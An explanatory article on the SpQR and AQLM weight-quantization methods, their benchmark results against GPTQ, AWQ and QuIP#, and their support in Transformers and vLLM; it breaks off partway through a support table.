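# Adoption of Yandex Research's quantization methods in open-weight model software

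## How SpQR and AQLM compress a model

SpQR and AQLM are quantization methods, which store a large language model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with fewer bits each so that the model runs in less memory. Yandex Research, the research arm of the Russian technology company Yandex, developed them with the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) and other partners, and published them in 2023 and 2024. They matter most for open-weight models such as Meta's Llama family, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone with a large enough machine can run them. Hugging Face's Transformers library and the serving engine vLLM, two of the main programs for running these models, added support for AQLM, but vLLM later removed it.

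SpQR and AQLM were joint work between Yandex and other institutions, so "Yandex methods" is only a convenient label. Tim Dettmers of the University of Washington shared first authorship of *SpQR* (2023) with Ruslan Svirschevski, Vage Egiazarian and Denis Kuznedelev, who all had Yandex affiliations. Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues introduced AQLM in *Extreme Compression of Large Language Models via Additive Quantization* (2024). The paper's three lead authors worked at Yandex Research and at two Moscow universities, HSE and Skoltech, while the corresponding author, Dan Alistarh, was at ISTA. Alistarh and a second ISTA author, Elias Frantar, had also written GPTQ, the older method most often compared with these two.

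### Memory, rounding and calibration

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so its weights take up 140 GB. At 2 bits they need less than 20 GB (Tseng, Chee and colleagues, 2024, *QuIP#*). Most consumer graphics cards (GPUs) have 8 to 24 GB of memory (Malinovskii, Mazur and colleagues, 2024, *PV-Tuning*), and some of that has to stay free for the attention cache, the working memory that a model fills as it processes text. Even if the weights could use all 24 GB, a 70-billion-parameter model would have to average under about 2.7 bits per weight to fit. The common choice of 4 bits takes 35 GB, which is too large for these cards.

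The simplest way to quantize weights is to round them. For each group of weights, this method places 2^b evenly spaced levels from the smallest weight to the largest, where b is the number of bits, and stores each weight as the number of its nearest level. It also stores the group's scale (the distance between levels) and zero point (where the levels start). With 3 bits there are eight levels. If a group runs from −0.4 to 1.0, the levels are 0.2 apart, and a weight of 0.13 is decoded as 0.2. If the same group also contains a weight of 6.6, the levels are 1.0 apart, and the 0.13 is decoded as 0.6. One outlier therefore reduces the precision of all the other weights in its group, and the methods below differ a good deal in how they handle this.

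Rounding errors matter only through their effect on what a layer computes. A linear layer multiplies its weight matrix W by its inputs X, so a sensible aim is to find quantized weights Ŵ that keep the squared difference in output small:

‖WX − ŴX‖²

Finding X requires running sample text through the model, a step called calibration. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) uses this objective, as do SpQR and AQLM. GPTQ rounds the matrix one column at a time and, after each column, adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to offset the error. An earlier algorithm chose the best rounding order for each row separately. Frantar and colleagues found that one fixed order for all rows works about as well. All rows can then share the slow matrix algebra, so the method scales to models with 175 billion parameters. *G²PTQ* (2026) still uses GPTQ as a baseline.

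The usual measure of a compressed model's quality is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model assigns to each next token (word or word fragment) in a test text. A model that always split its probability evenly among five tokens, one of them correct, would score 5. Lower scores are better. Because the average is taken over tokens, scores are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary.

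### SpQR: a few weights at full precision

Dettmers and colleagues found that in some matrices, 1% of the weights account for over 75% of the total quantization error. SpQR (Sparse-Quantized Representation) therefore keeps roughly 1% of the weights in 16 bits and compresses the rest to 3 or 4 bits.

It needs a way to tell which weights are the sensitive ones. Size alone is a poor guide, and so is the rounding error of the weight taken by itself, because two weights with correlated inputs can cancel each other's errors: round one up and the other down, and the output hardly moves. The authors therefore define the sensitivity of a weight as the smallest possible change in the layer's output when that weight is rounded and every other weight in the matrix may move freely to compensate. This has a closed form:

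s = (w − quant(w))² / (2h)

Here w is the weight, quant(w) is its rounded value, and h is the diagonal entry of the inverse matrix (XXᵀ)⁻¹ that belongs to the weight's input. The constant 2 does not affect the ranking. When other inputs can substitute for this one, h is large and the score falls. GPTQ already computes the inverse matrix as it runs, so SpQR can get the scores with almost no extra computation and can score each weight at its current value, after the adjustments for earlier columns.

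The SpQR paper maps these scores for LLaMA-65B and finds sensitive rows and partial rows, sensitive columns, stripes 128 weights wide that match single attention heads, and many scattered sensitive weights that fit no pattern. The format uses one method for small runs of similar weights and another for the scattered ones.

For the runs, SpQR uses very small groups, typically 8 to 32 weights, each with its own scale and zero point. A 16-bit scale and a 16-bit zero point for every 16 weights would add 2 bits per weight, too much overhead for low-bit quantization. SpQR therefore quantizes the scales and zero points too, commonly to 3 bits, in groups of their own. This cuts the overhead to 6/16, or 0.375, bits per weight. The 16-bit numbers that describe the second level of groups add another 0.25 bits per weight if those groups hold 16 entries each.

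SpQR marks a weight as an outlier if keeping it in 16 bits lowers the error by at least a set threshold. It then computes the scales for each group without the outliers, which shrinks the range and brings the levels closer together, and runs GPTQ on the remaining weights. The stored 16-bit number is usually not the original weight, because GPTQ can also adjust the outliers to compensate for errors elsewhere. A weight may therefore be marked as an outlier because adjusting it helps compensate for errors in others.

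Each outlier takes about 32 bits, 16 for the value and 16 for its column number, so 1% of outliers adds about 0.32 bits per weight. A "3-bit" SpQR model with groups of 16 and 1% of outliers therefore averages just under 4 bits per weight. The SpQR paper's worked example, with second-level groups of 32 and 0.4% of outliers, averages 3.63.

This design is harder to run because each matrix holds two kinds of data. To multiply by it, a GPU has to expand the dense low-bit part and separately handle a sparse list of outliers at irregular positions. Dettmers and colleagues wrote a special routine for the sparse part but did not merge it with the dense routine, because they considered this very difficult. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, also found that protecting up to 1% of weight channels, chosen by the size of the inputs they multiply, removes much of the damage, but they judged mixed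 precision too awkward to implement. AWQ instead multiplies the important channels by a factor before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor, which shrinks the relative error on those channels and leaves every weight in the same low-bit format.

### AQLM: sums of codebook entries

Rounding each weight separately to 2 bits is very coarse because it leaves only four possible values. AQLM, short for Additive Quantization of Language Models, encodes several weights together, an idea that comes from vector search. *Additive Quantization for Extreme Vector Compression* (Babenko and Lempitsky, 2014) approximated each vector in a large database as a sum of M codewords, one from each of M tables, or codebooks. The database stores only M index numbers for each vector, and a program can still efficiently compute distances and scalar products with a new query vector. Artem Babenko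 also co-wrote the AQLM paper.

Compressing a linear layer is similar to compressing a search database. The layer takes scalar products between its input and each row of its weight matrix, so the rows correspond to database entries and the inputs to queries. Future search queries are unknown, but calibration text gives a good sample of a layer's inputs, and Egiazarian and colleagues changed the original search method to use this sample.

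AQLM splits each row of a weight matrix into groups of g consecutive weights, usually eight. It represents each group as the sum of M vectors, one from each of M codebooks. Each codebook holds 2^B vectors, so an index takes B bits. Every matrix has its own codebooks, and every row has one scale. AQLM chooses the codebooks and indices (the codes) to minimise the output error ‖WX − ŴX‖². The algorithm alternates between optimising the codebook entries, which are continuous, and the codes, which are discrete.

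AQLM begins with K-means clustering, a standard way to sort points around a given number of centres. The centres of the weight groups become the first codebook. The algorithm then subtracts the nearest centre from each group and clusters the remainders to get the second codebook, repeating this for each further codebook. In a test on one layer of Llama 2 70B, codebooks that started with random values needed many more training steps. The researchers expect that training from random codebooks would take an extremely long time for the largest models.

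AQLM then searches for better codes while keeping the codebooks fixed. The inputs to different groups are correlated, so an error in one group can offset an error in another, and picking the nearest codebook entry for each group would ignore this. Trying every combination is infeasible, so AQLM uses a beam search. It keeps a small number of the best code assignments found so far, tries replacing one code in each with every entry in the codebook, and keeps the best of the results. It can do this for all rows of the matrix in parallel. A longer calibration text does not slow the search, because the objective depends on the calibration inputs only through the product XXᵀ, which the program computes once beforehand.

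AQLM then holds the codes fixed and updates the codebooks. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, but finding it would mean inverting a large matrix. AQLM instead runs 100 steps of Adam, a common gradient-based optimiser, which also adjusts the row scales. It alternates between updating the codes and updating the codebooks until the error stops falling.

The steps described so far handle each matrix separately. But a transformer model is a stack of blocks, each with several linear layers (seven in Llama 2), and errors in one layer feed into the next. Once AQLM has quantized all the layers of a block, it therefore trains the whole block to reproduce the outputs it gave before quantization. This training adjusts the codebooks, the scales and the few parameters that remain unquantized, while the codes stay fixed. In the paper's tests, nearly all the benefit came from adjusting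 the codebooks. The outputs of the compressed block then serve as inputs for calibrating the next one, so later blocks can correct for some of the earlier errors. The final version of the paper adds end-to-end fine-tuning, in which the whole quantized model is briefly trained to match the original's predictions, a step adopted from QuIP#.

### The storage arithmetic

Names such as 1x16 and 2x8 give the number of codebooks and the bits per index, and "g8" means groups of eight weights. In the 1x16 g8 scheme, one 16-bit index stands for eight weights, which is 2 bits per weight. This scheme has only one codebook, so there are no vectors to add together, and it is plain vector quantization with AQLM's training procedure.

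The codebook itself also takes space. It has 65,536 entries of eight values at 16 bits each, about 8.4 million bits or 1 MB, and there is one for every matrix. For a matrix with R rows and C columns the full average is

(16·g·M·2^B + R·(C/g)·M·B + 16·R) / (R·C)

where the terms stand for the codebooks, the codes and the row scales. The codebook term does not grow with the matrix, so it weighs most on small models. A block of Llama 2 7B has four attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and three feed-forward matrices of 4,096 by 11,008, some 202 million weights together. Seven codebooks add 59 million bits to that, or 0.29 bits per weight. In the 70B model a block has about 856 million weights, and the same seven codebooks add only 0.07. Hence the 2.29 and 2.07 bits that Egiazarian and colleagues report. Their tables also list a 7B model at 2.02 bits, and the formula gives that figure for a 15-bit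 index, which saves an eighth of a bit on the codes and halves the codebook.

These averages exclude anything the method does not quantize, such as the token embeddings, so a finished file is somewhat larger than the parameter count multiplied by the average bits per parameter.

The 2x8 g8 scheme also stores eight weights in 16 bits, as two 8-bit indices. Its two codebooks have 256 entries each and take only about 8 KB per matrix, so the largest matrices of Llama 2 70B average 2.002 bits per weight. Both schemes can represent 65,536 patterns, but 2x8 fits the weights less closely because each pattern must be the sum of two vectors, one from each codebook, whereas 1x16 can give each pattern whatever values fit best. The advantage of 2x8 is that its codebooks fit easily in the small, fast memory close to a GPU's arithmetic units. The 1 MB codebook of 1x16 is too large even for the 256 KB of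 fastest cache on NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre card.

Tseng and colleagues at Cornell University designed QuIP#, AQLM's closest rival in 2024, around that limit. QuIP# first multiplies each weight matrix by random rotations, which spread outliers across many entries and make the weights roughly follow a bell curve. Since all the matrices then have similar distributions, they can share one fixed codebook, which the team built from the E8 lattice, a highly symmetric arrangement of points in eight dimensions. Because of this symmetry, a program can reconstruct all 65,536 codebook entries from a table of 256, which takes up 1 KB.

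### PV-Tuning and HIGGS

Two later methods from overlapping groups of authors address different weak points of AQLM. One of them, PV-Tuning, updates the codes, which AQLM freezes before fine-tuning starts. Malinovskii and colleagues, from Yandex, ISTA, King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia and elsewhere, alternate between training the codebooks by ordinary gradient descent and revising the codes. Revising the codes is difficult because a gradient step changes each weight only slightly, while neighbouring codebook entries lie far apart, so the nearest entry is nearly always the same as before and the code doesn't change. Raising the learning rate until codes do change makes training diverge. At each step, PV-Tuning instead selects a small subset of weights with the largest desired change, moves those a long way and leaves all other codes alone. It works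 with GPTQ and other formats as well as AQLM. Because PV-Tuning alters only the values in the file, the tuned model runs on software that already supports the underlying format.

HIGGS requires no calibration. *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (Malinovskii, Panferov et al., 2024) shows that, for small enough errors, the rise in perplexity is approximately a weighted sum over layers of the relative squared error in the weights. Each layer's coefficient does not depend on the quantization method. If that holds, a quantizer can minimise the error in the weights for a given layer and bit budget without using sample text. HIGGS applies a random rotation (a Hadamard transform, as in QuIP#) to make the weights roughly Gaussian, then rounds them, singly or in small groups, to a grid that is optimal for Gaussian values. The grid needs computing only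 once for a given size, so a program can quantize a model while loading it. The theorem also gives a way to divide bits unevenly between layers. In the paper's test on Llama 3.1 8B, predicted and measured perplexity agreed above about 3 bits but diverged below that, in the range AQLM is designed for.

### What a method needs before others can use it

A published algorithm needs a file format and kernels before people can download and run models compressed with it. The file format specifies how indices, codebooks, scales and any outliers are stored on disk. Kernels are low-level routines that multiply by compressed weights on a particular kind of processor. Without a suitable kernel, a program must first expand the weights to 16 bits, which loses much of the benefit of compression. A general program such as Transformers or vLLM also needs a loader, which is code that recognises the format,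 builds the layers and calls the right kernel.

The more elaborate formats are at a disadvantage in kernel support. The HIGGS paper puts the largest practical lookup table on a modern GPU at about 2^10 entries, and AQLM's 1x16 scheme has 64 times as many. Malinovskii and colleagues concede that HIGGS combined with GPTQ was less accurate at 2 bits than AQLM and QuIP#, but they argue that the complexity of those two formats leaves them with "very limited kernel support". They were promoting a simpler design of their own, though the AQLM paper also describes kernels only for "a few hardware-friendly configurations". AWQ was easier to support because its weights are ordinary 4-bit integers with scales. Lin and colleagues list Transformers, vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM among the software that had adopted it.

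The remaining requirement is checkpoints, which are files of already quantized weights. For a method like HIGGS they are a convenience, since any user can compress a model while loading it. AQLM depends on them far more, because quantizing a 70-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 14 days on a single A100, a data-centre GPU. The method was meant to help people with one consumer card, who can hardly make such a file themselves.

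## Experiments comparing the methods with GPTQ, AWQ and QuIP#

Most published comparisons of these methods date from 2024 and come from the methods' own developers. The main ones are in the AQLM paper, for which Egiazarian and colleagues compressed the 7, 13 and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 (7B, 13B and 70B) and two models from the French company Mistral AI, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral. They measured perplexity on WikiText-2, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and on C4, a collection of web pages. They also averaged accuracy over five multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science: WinoGrande, PiQA, HellaSwag, and the easy and challenge parts of ARC. These tests were "zero-shot", meaning the models saw no worked examples first. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly useful for comparing the methods with each other.

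The team ran GPTQ and SpQR itself, using the same calibration text as for AQLM. For QuIP# on Llama 2, it used the compressed models that the QuIP# team had published. The experiments did not include AWQ.

### Accuracy at the same number of bits

The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity for Llama 2 7B, which scores 5.12 unquantized. Most figures come from Egiazarian and colleagues. The 4-bit score for fine-tuned QuIP# comes from Tseng and colleagues, and the PV-Tuning score from Malinovskii and colleagues.

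| Method | About 2 bits | About 3 bits | About 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | – | 8.06 | 5.49 |
| SpQR | – | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| QuIP#, early version | 8.22 | – | 5.29 |
| AQLM | 6.59 | 5.46 | 5.21 |
| QuIP# with end-to-end fine-tuning | 6.19 | 5.41 | 5.19 |
| AQLM with end-to-end fine-tuning | 6.14 | 5.38 | – |
| AQLM with PV-Tuning | 5.84 | – | – |

At 3 bits AQLM does much better than both older methods, GPTQ and SpQR, though the settings put them at a disadvantage. GPTQ ran without small groups, so each scale covered many weights. The team stored most of SpQR's weights in 2 bits, fewer than it was designed for, to bring its average down to 3 bits. At 4 bits the methods are much closer, and SpQR trails AQLM by 0.07. Larger models also degrade less. At 3 bits Llama 2 70B scores 4.40 with GPTQ and 3.36 with AQLM, against 3.12 unquantized.

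The nearest 2024 comparison with AWQ is in the QuIP# paper, where Tseng and colleagues reuse AWQ results from another team. The test passages there are 2,048 tokens long instead of 4,096, which raises every score, so the unquantized 7B model scores 5.47. At 4 bits, AWQ scores 6.15 and QuIP# scores 5.56. AWQ fails completely near 2 bits, a range it was not designed for.

AQLM's lead over QuIP# at 2 bits, a perplexity of 6.59 against 8.22, came mostly from fine-tuning. AQLM's score included its block-by-block training. The QuIP# models had no fine-tuning, since Tseng and colleagues list the same 8.22 for QuIP# with fine-tuning switched off. When Egiazarian and colleagues switched off block training in an earlier version of AQLM, its perplexity rose from 6.93 to 8.18, close to QuIP#'s. Once both methods had end-to-end fine-tuning, they scored almost the same, with AQLM at 6.14 and QuIP# at 6.19.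 The gaps were also small for the larger models, at 5.33 against 5.35 for 13B and 3.83 against 3.91 for 70B.

Learned codebooks therefore compressed the weights about as well as QuIP#'s fixed lattice, but they had the advantage that they could be trained further. Tseng and colleagues credit AQLM with introducing fine-tuning to this kind of quantization, and adopted a version of it themselves. Each paper also compared its method with an old version of the other. Tseng and colleagues complain that the AQLM paper used outdated QuIP# results, but their own tables use AQLM's figures from January 2024, including the 6.93.

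Coding weights in groups rather than one by one made a much larger difference. With block training added, GPTQ at 2.14 bits still scored 16.77, against 6.64 for AQLM at 2.02. Malinovskii and colleagues later applied full PV-Tuning to both formats, which lowered the score to 8.49 for GPTQ and 6.13 for a 2x8 AQLM model. They also found that keeping outliers in high precision, the main idea of SpQR, helps much less once fine-tuning can adjust the other weights to compensate.

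The results against QuIP# vary by model. On Mistral 7B at 2 bits, before end-to-end fine-tuning, QuIP# had a lower (better) perplexity than AQLM, at 6.02 compared with 6.32. On Mixtral, AQLM had the lower perplexity, at 4.61 compared with 4.75.

PV-Tuning improved AQLM's 2-bit perplexity at every size of Llama 2, to 5.84 (7B), 5.12 (13B) and 3.78 (70B). The main table of the PV-Tuning paper also shows the accuracy of 2-bit Llama 2 70B rising from 68.75% with AQLM to 70.72%, but these two figures come from different evaluations. The 68.75% is from the AQLM paper, where the unquantized model scored 70.17%, compared with 72.40% in the PV-Tuning paper. The PV-Tuning paper's appendix lists 70.35% for AQLM, which reduces the gain from about 2 points to 0.4.

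### A large model at 2 bits or a small one at 4

With a fixed amount of memory, the alternative to a large model at 2 bits may be a smaller model at a higher precision. Llama 2 13B at 2 bits, for example, is about as large as Llama 2 7B at 4 bits, so the 2-bit format is worth using only if the 13B model still performs better.

| Model | Bits per weight | WikiText-2 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unquantized | 16 | 5.12 | 6.63 |
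| 7B, AQLM | 4.04 | 5.21 | 6.75 |
| 13B, QuIP# (early version) | 2.01 | 6.06 | 8.07 |
| 13B, AQLM | 1.97 | 5.60 | 7.49 |
| 13B, AQLM with end-to-end fine-tuning | 1.97 | 5.33 | 7.19 |
| 13B, AQLM | 2.53 | 5.13 | 6.82 |
| 13B, AQLM with PV-Tuning | 1.97 | 5.12 | 6.83 |
| 13B, AQLM with PV-Tuning | 2.19 | 5.05 | 6.74 |

Egiazarian and colleagues report that the 2-bit QuIP# model does much worse in this comparison, scoring 6.06 against 5.21, and that their own 2-bit model also does worse. They put AQLM's break-even point at around 2.5 bits, where the 13B model scores 5.13 and a slightly larger 5-bit version of the 7B model scores 5.16.

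Malinovskii and colleagues claim that PV-Tuning lowers the break-even point to 2 bits. It does on WikiText-2, where the 2-bit 13B model also matches the unquantized 7B model, which takes about four times as much memory. The average accuracies of these two models are also close, at 64.92% and 64.80%. On C4, however, the 4-bit 7B model is still slightly ahead, with a perplexity of 6.75 against 6.83 for the 2-bit 13B model. PV-Tuning breaks even on C4 at about 2.2 bits, and AQLM without PV-Tuning does so somewhere above 2.5.

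The case for 2 bits is much stronger for the 70B model. At 2.07 bits it takes up about 18 GB and scores 3.94 with plain AQLM, while the unquantized 13B model takes up 26 GB and scores 4.57. This is partly because Meta released no Llama 2 model between 13B and 70B. In a family with more closely spaced sizes, the 2-bit model would be compared with a stronger unquantized model.

The damage from 2-bit quantization is clearer on harder tests than in perplexity. Egiazarian and colleagues also ran their fine-tuned 2-bit models on MMLU, which has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and on GSM8K, which has multi-step school mathematics problems. The 7B model fell from 45.9% to 38.5% on MMLU and from 14.6% to 5.3% on GSM8K. The 70B model lost less, falling from 68.8% to 65.3% on MMLU and from 56.3% to 47.9% on GSM8K. Models quantized with QuIP# lost about as much. The 2-bit 13B model beat the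 unquantized 7B model on MMLU, with 48.8%, but was slightly behind it on GSM8K, with 13.8%.

The project's code repository, *AQLM*, lists MMLU scores for newer models, all quantized without PV-Tuning. On this test, where random guessing would score 0.25, Llama 3 8B drops from 0.65 to 0.56 and Llama 3 70B from 0.79 to 0.75. The largest listed drop, from 0.59 to 0.44, is for an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B in the faster 2x8 scheme.

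### Speed

When a model generates text for a single user, the GPU has to read all the weights from memory for every token, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. With 2-bit weights, the GPU reads an eighth as much data as with 16-bit weights, so the model could run several times faster if decoding the weights takes little time.

Decoding uses up most of that gain in the 1x16 scheme. On an RTX 3090, a consumer card with 24 GB of memory, Egiazarian and colleagues found that a single layer ran 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast with 1x16 as at 16 bits. With 2x8, a layer ran 1.6 times as fast for the 7B model and 3 times as fast for the 70B model. The 1x16 scheme is slower because the GPU looks up codebook entries in an unpredictable order, and the 1x16 codebook is too large for the GPU's fastest cache.

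For whole models the gains were similar. Llama 2 7B produced 54 tokens per second at 16 bits, 65 with 1x16 and 114 with 2x8. The 16-bit baseline looks fair, since *CurveTQ* (2026), a paper on a newer method, reports 52 for the same model and card. The AQLM paper also gives 16-bit speeds for 13B and 70B, but those models do not fit in the card's memory at 16 bits.

The faster 2x8 scheme is less accurate than 1x16. With end-to-end fine-tuning, the 2x8 version of the 7B model has a perplexity of 6.57 on WikiText-2, against 5.92 for the 1x16 version, which uses 2.29 bits per weight. PV-Tuning narrows the gap to 5.90 against 5.68, according to the *AQLM* repository. On an ordinary Intel processor, AQLM with small codebooks ran single layers up to four times as fast as 32-bit weights, but the 70B model produced less than one token per second.

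Other teams' measurements are much less favourable. Tseng and colleagues timed 1x16 AQLM on an RTX 4090 at 20.6 tokens per second, compared with 33.1 for 16-bit weights and 106.3 for QuIP#. Software probably explains some of the disagreement with the AQLM paper. The 16-bit model ran more slowly on this newer card than on the AQLM team's RTX 3090, which suggests that something other than memory was limiting its speed. The AQLM team had compiled its models into CUDA graphs, which let the GPU replay a recorded sequence of operations instead of launching each one separately. The team claims a threefold speedup from this in its repository.

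Two tests of Llama 3.1 8B on data-centre cards agree with Tseng and colleagues. One is in *Selecting a quantization method*, Hugging Face's guide for Transformers users. The other is in *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models*, by Aizpurua, Singh and Orús (2026), who all work at Multiverse Computing, which has its own compression method. The absolute speeds they report look too high for a model generating one text at a time, so only the ratios between them are useful.

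| Test | GPU | Model and scheme | AQLM speed (16-bit = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egiazarian and colleagues | RTX 3090 | Llama 2 7B, 2x8 | 2.11 |
| Egiazarian and colleagues | RTX 3090 | Llama 2 7B, 1x16 | 1.20 |
| Malinovskii and colleagues | RTX 3090 | Llama 2 7B, 1x16 | 1.14 |
| Tseng and colleagues | RTX 4090 | Llama 2 7B, 1x16 | 0.62 |
| Hugging Face | A100 | Llama 3.1 8B, 2-bit | 0.57 |
| Aizpurua and colleagues | H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, 2-bit | 0.47 |

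One likely reason for the low figures at the bottom is that data-centre cards have faster memory, so reading fewer bytes saves less time, while the lookups are still needed. AWQ requires much less decoding, and it was faster than 16-bit weights in both of these tests, by 11% in Hugging Face's and by a factor of 2.1 in the other. On Llama 3.1 70B, Hugging Face measured 15.7 tokens per second for AWQ and 6.8 for AQLM, each on one A100.

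SpQR has had far less attention. Tseng and colleagues report that QuIP# generates text more than 40% faster than SpQR at the same or better quality. Hugging Face's benchmark has no SpQR results.

### The cost of producing a checkpoint

Quantizing a 7B model with AQLM takes about a day on one A100. For an 8B model on an A100, Hugging Face gives about 20 minutes for GPTQ and 10 for AWQ. Quantizing to the formats of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, is even faster. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) lists times between 27 and 43 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B.

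Using more GPUs shortens quantization time, but not proportionally. The *AQLM* repository lists 3 days and 18 hours for a 70B model on eight A100s, or 30 GPU-days, compared with 10 to 14 on a single GPU. Looser settings can make quantization two to four times as fast, with some loss of accuracy.

Fine-tuning takes additional time. Egiazarian and colleagues report that end-to-end fine-tuning takes 3 to 6 hours on four A100s for a 7B model and 1 to 2 days on eight for a 70B model. The longest PV-Tuning run, on eight GPUs, outperformed every competing method after 2 days and stopped improving after 8 days. QuIP# reached about the same accuracy as fine-tuned AQLM with much less compute. Tseng and colleagues report around 50 GPU-hours of fine-tuning for a 70B model.

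AQLM also needs more calibration text than GPTQ, which stops improving after about 256 passages. A 2.3-bit Llama 2 7B scored 6.99 on average with 128 passages and 6.27 with 4,096.

Each model has to be quantized only once, and everyone who downloads the checkpoint benefits. But someone has to repeat the work for every new release and every variant that users fine-tune.

### Tests by others and newer rivals

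Researchers who benchmark their own method choose the models, the tests and the settings for competing methods, and they know how to get the best results from their own code. Their benchmarks cannot show how the method performs in the software that other people use, or whether it would still lead if the competing methods were tuned with equal care. The papers above also mostly measured speed on one text at a time, so they give little idea of how AQLM performs on a server with many users.

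Hugging Face's benchmark addresses some of these problems. It covers Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and compares AQLM directly with AWQ. The table reports accuracy as the average over four tests (TruthfulQA, ARC-challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande) and memory as the peak during use.

| Method | Bits | 8B accuracy | 8B memory | 70B accuracy | 70B memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 16 | 61.1% | 16.8 GB | 69.3% | 142.3 GB |
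| AWQ | 4 | 60.1% | 8.1 GB | 67.9% | 43.8 GB |
| GPTQ | 4 | 59.5% | 6.5 GB | 68.4% | 42.4 GB |
| HIGGS | 4 | 59.3% | 6.8 GB | 35.8% | 41.5 GB |
| AQLM with PV-Tuning | 2 | 57.1% | 4.8 GB | 66.3% | 23.1 GB |
| VPTQ | 2 | 54.1% | 5.3 GB | 64.1% | 24.9 GB |
| GPTQ | 2 | 36.4% | 11.0 GB | 41.2% | – |

AQLM is the most accurate of the 2-bit methods here, ahead of VPTQ, which also encodes weights in groups. It scores 3 points lower than AWQ on the 8B model and 1.6 points lower on the 70B model. Each average has a sampling error of roughly 0.6 points, so the gap on the 8B model is clear, the gap on the 70B model is less so, and the ranking of the 4-bit methods on the 8B model is unreliable. The 8B model takes up only about 3 GB less with AQLM than with AWQ, but the 70B model takes up 20 GB less. The 70B model quantized with AQLM still scores 5 points higher than the unquantized 8B model.

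HIGGS scored close to random guessing on the 70B model, as did two other 4-bit methods in the benchmark. All three did well on the 8B model, so the cause is more likely a fault in the software or the set-up than in the methods.

Other evaluations have left out 2-bit formats. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtic, Marques et al., 2025) studied the whole Llama 3.1 family at only 8 and 4 bits, even though Dan Alistarh co-authored both this paper and AQLM.

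AQLM was the most accurate 2-bit method only briefly. *QTIP* (2024), whose first author had also led the work on QuIP#, encodes long runs of weights together and computes their values as needed instead of looking them up in a large table. In results that again come from a rival team, QTIP beat the fine-tuned versions of AQLM and QuIP# at almost all model sizes, even without fine-tuning. In the same results, it matched or beat PV-Tuning and ran much faster, because PV-Tuning keeps AQLM's slow format.

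Work on 2-bit formats has continued, but the results in newer papers are hard to compare with AQLM's. *Leech Lattice Vector Quantization for Efficient LLM Compression* (2026) uses a 24-dimensional lattice instead of QuIP#'s eight-dimensional one, and reports a best perplexity of 9.73 for Llama 3.2 3B at 2 bits. The AQLM project has published a 2-bit version of the same model without giving its perplexity. *CurveTQ* (October 2026) compares speed with QTIP and a method called Proteus, but not with AQLM.

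## The record of support in Transformers and vLLM

Transformers and vLLM both added support for AQLM in 2024. The Transformers developers accepted a short loader and relied on the AQLM team's package for the kernels. The vLLM developers put AQLM kernels into vLLM itself, then deleted them in August 2025.

### AQLM in Transformers

Andrei Panferov, a co-author of the AQLM paper, contributed the loader in early 2024, using a Yandex email address. In *AQLM quantizer support*, Panferov, Belkada and colleagues limited the loader to models that are already quantized. To quantize a model themselves, users have to run the code in the AQLM repository and then load the result in Transformers.

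An AQLM checkpoint comes with a few settings, mainly the group size, the number of codebooks and the bits per index. Transformers reads them and defaults to the 1x16 g8 scheme if one is missing. It builds the model with empty layers, replacing each ordinary linear layer with one from the aqlm package unless the settings exclude it. It then fills the new layers with the codes, codebooks and scales from the file. When the model runs, the package's kernels do the multiplication. The contribution also included a test that loads a 2-bit Mixtral and compares its continuation of "Hello my name is" with a stored sentence.

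AQLM support in Transformers takes about 250 lines of code, excluding tests. Hugging Face has little to maintain, and the AQLM team can improve its kernels without Hugging Face's review. But AQLM models will stop loading in Transformers if the AQLM package becomes incompatible with newer software.

Kernel support varies by scheme. The package has fast GPU kernels for 1x16 and 2x8. A more general GPU kernel accepts any number and size of codebooks, but reaches at most about 0.7 times the speed of the unquantized model. The fast CPU kernel works only with 8-bit indices, so 1x16 checkpoints, the most accurate kind, can't use it. In version 5.10.2, the Transformers page *AQLM* still had the speed figures from Panferov's original contribution, including a speedup of "up to ~1.3x" for 1x16. By then, 2-bit AQLM had been slower than 16-bit weights in Hugging Face's own benchmark of Llama 3.1 8B.

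Panferov's first version disabled training, but Transformers now supports training LoRA adapters on AQLM models through PEFT, Hugging Face's library for parameter-efficient fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the quantized weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices, so a user can adapt a model on a GPU without enough memory for the 16-bit version. However, Hugging Face recommends bitsandbytes, which rounds weights to 4 or 8 bits while the model loads, as the best established choice for this purpose.

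Support for Apple computers did not get as far. Panferov opened a draft pull request for it in March 2024, and it was still a draft that September, according to the AQLM repository's *Pull requests* page on GitHub. Two years later, Transformers still had no Apple support for AQLM.

### SpQR and HIGGS

SpQR took much longer to reach Transformers. According to the 2023 paper, it would become part of bitsandbytes, which Dettmers had created, but this apparently never happened. Hugging Face's *Overview* of quantization methods, from version 5.8.1 of Transformers, lists only 4-bit and 8-bit quantization for bitsandbytes and links SpQR to its authors' repository.

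A pull request to add SpQR to Transformers was opened in November 2024, almost a year and a half after the paper by Dettmers and colleagues. Version 4.49, from early 2025, could load one variant of SpQR, with 3-bit weights in 16 by 16 tiles. As with AQLM, users have to quantize models with the authors' code. The instructions hardly changed over the following year, and the SpQR example in version 5.10.2 was still the same compressed Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023.

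HIGGS is easier to use because Transformers itself quantizes the model while loading it. The kernels come from FLUTE, another outside library. HIGGS runs only on NVIDIA GPUs and does not support adapter training.

### Transformers in 2026

The table shows what Transformers 5.8.1 supported for these methods and for GPTQ and AWQ, according to Hugging Face.

| Method | Bits | NVIDIA GPU | AMD GPU | Intel GPU | Apple GPU | CPU | Quantizes while loading | Adapter training (PEFT) |
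|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 1–2 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
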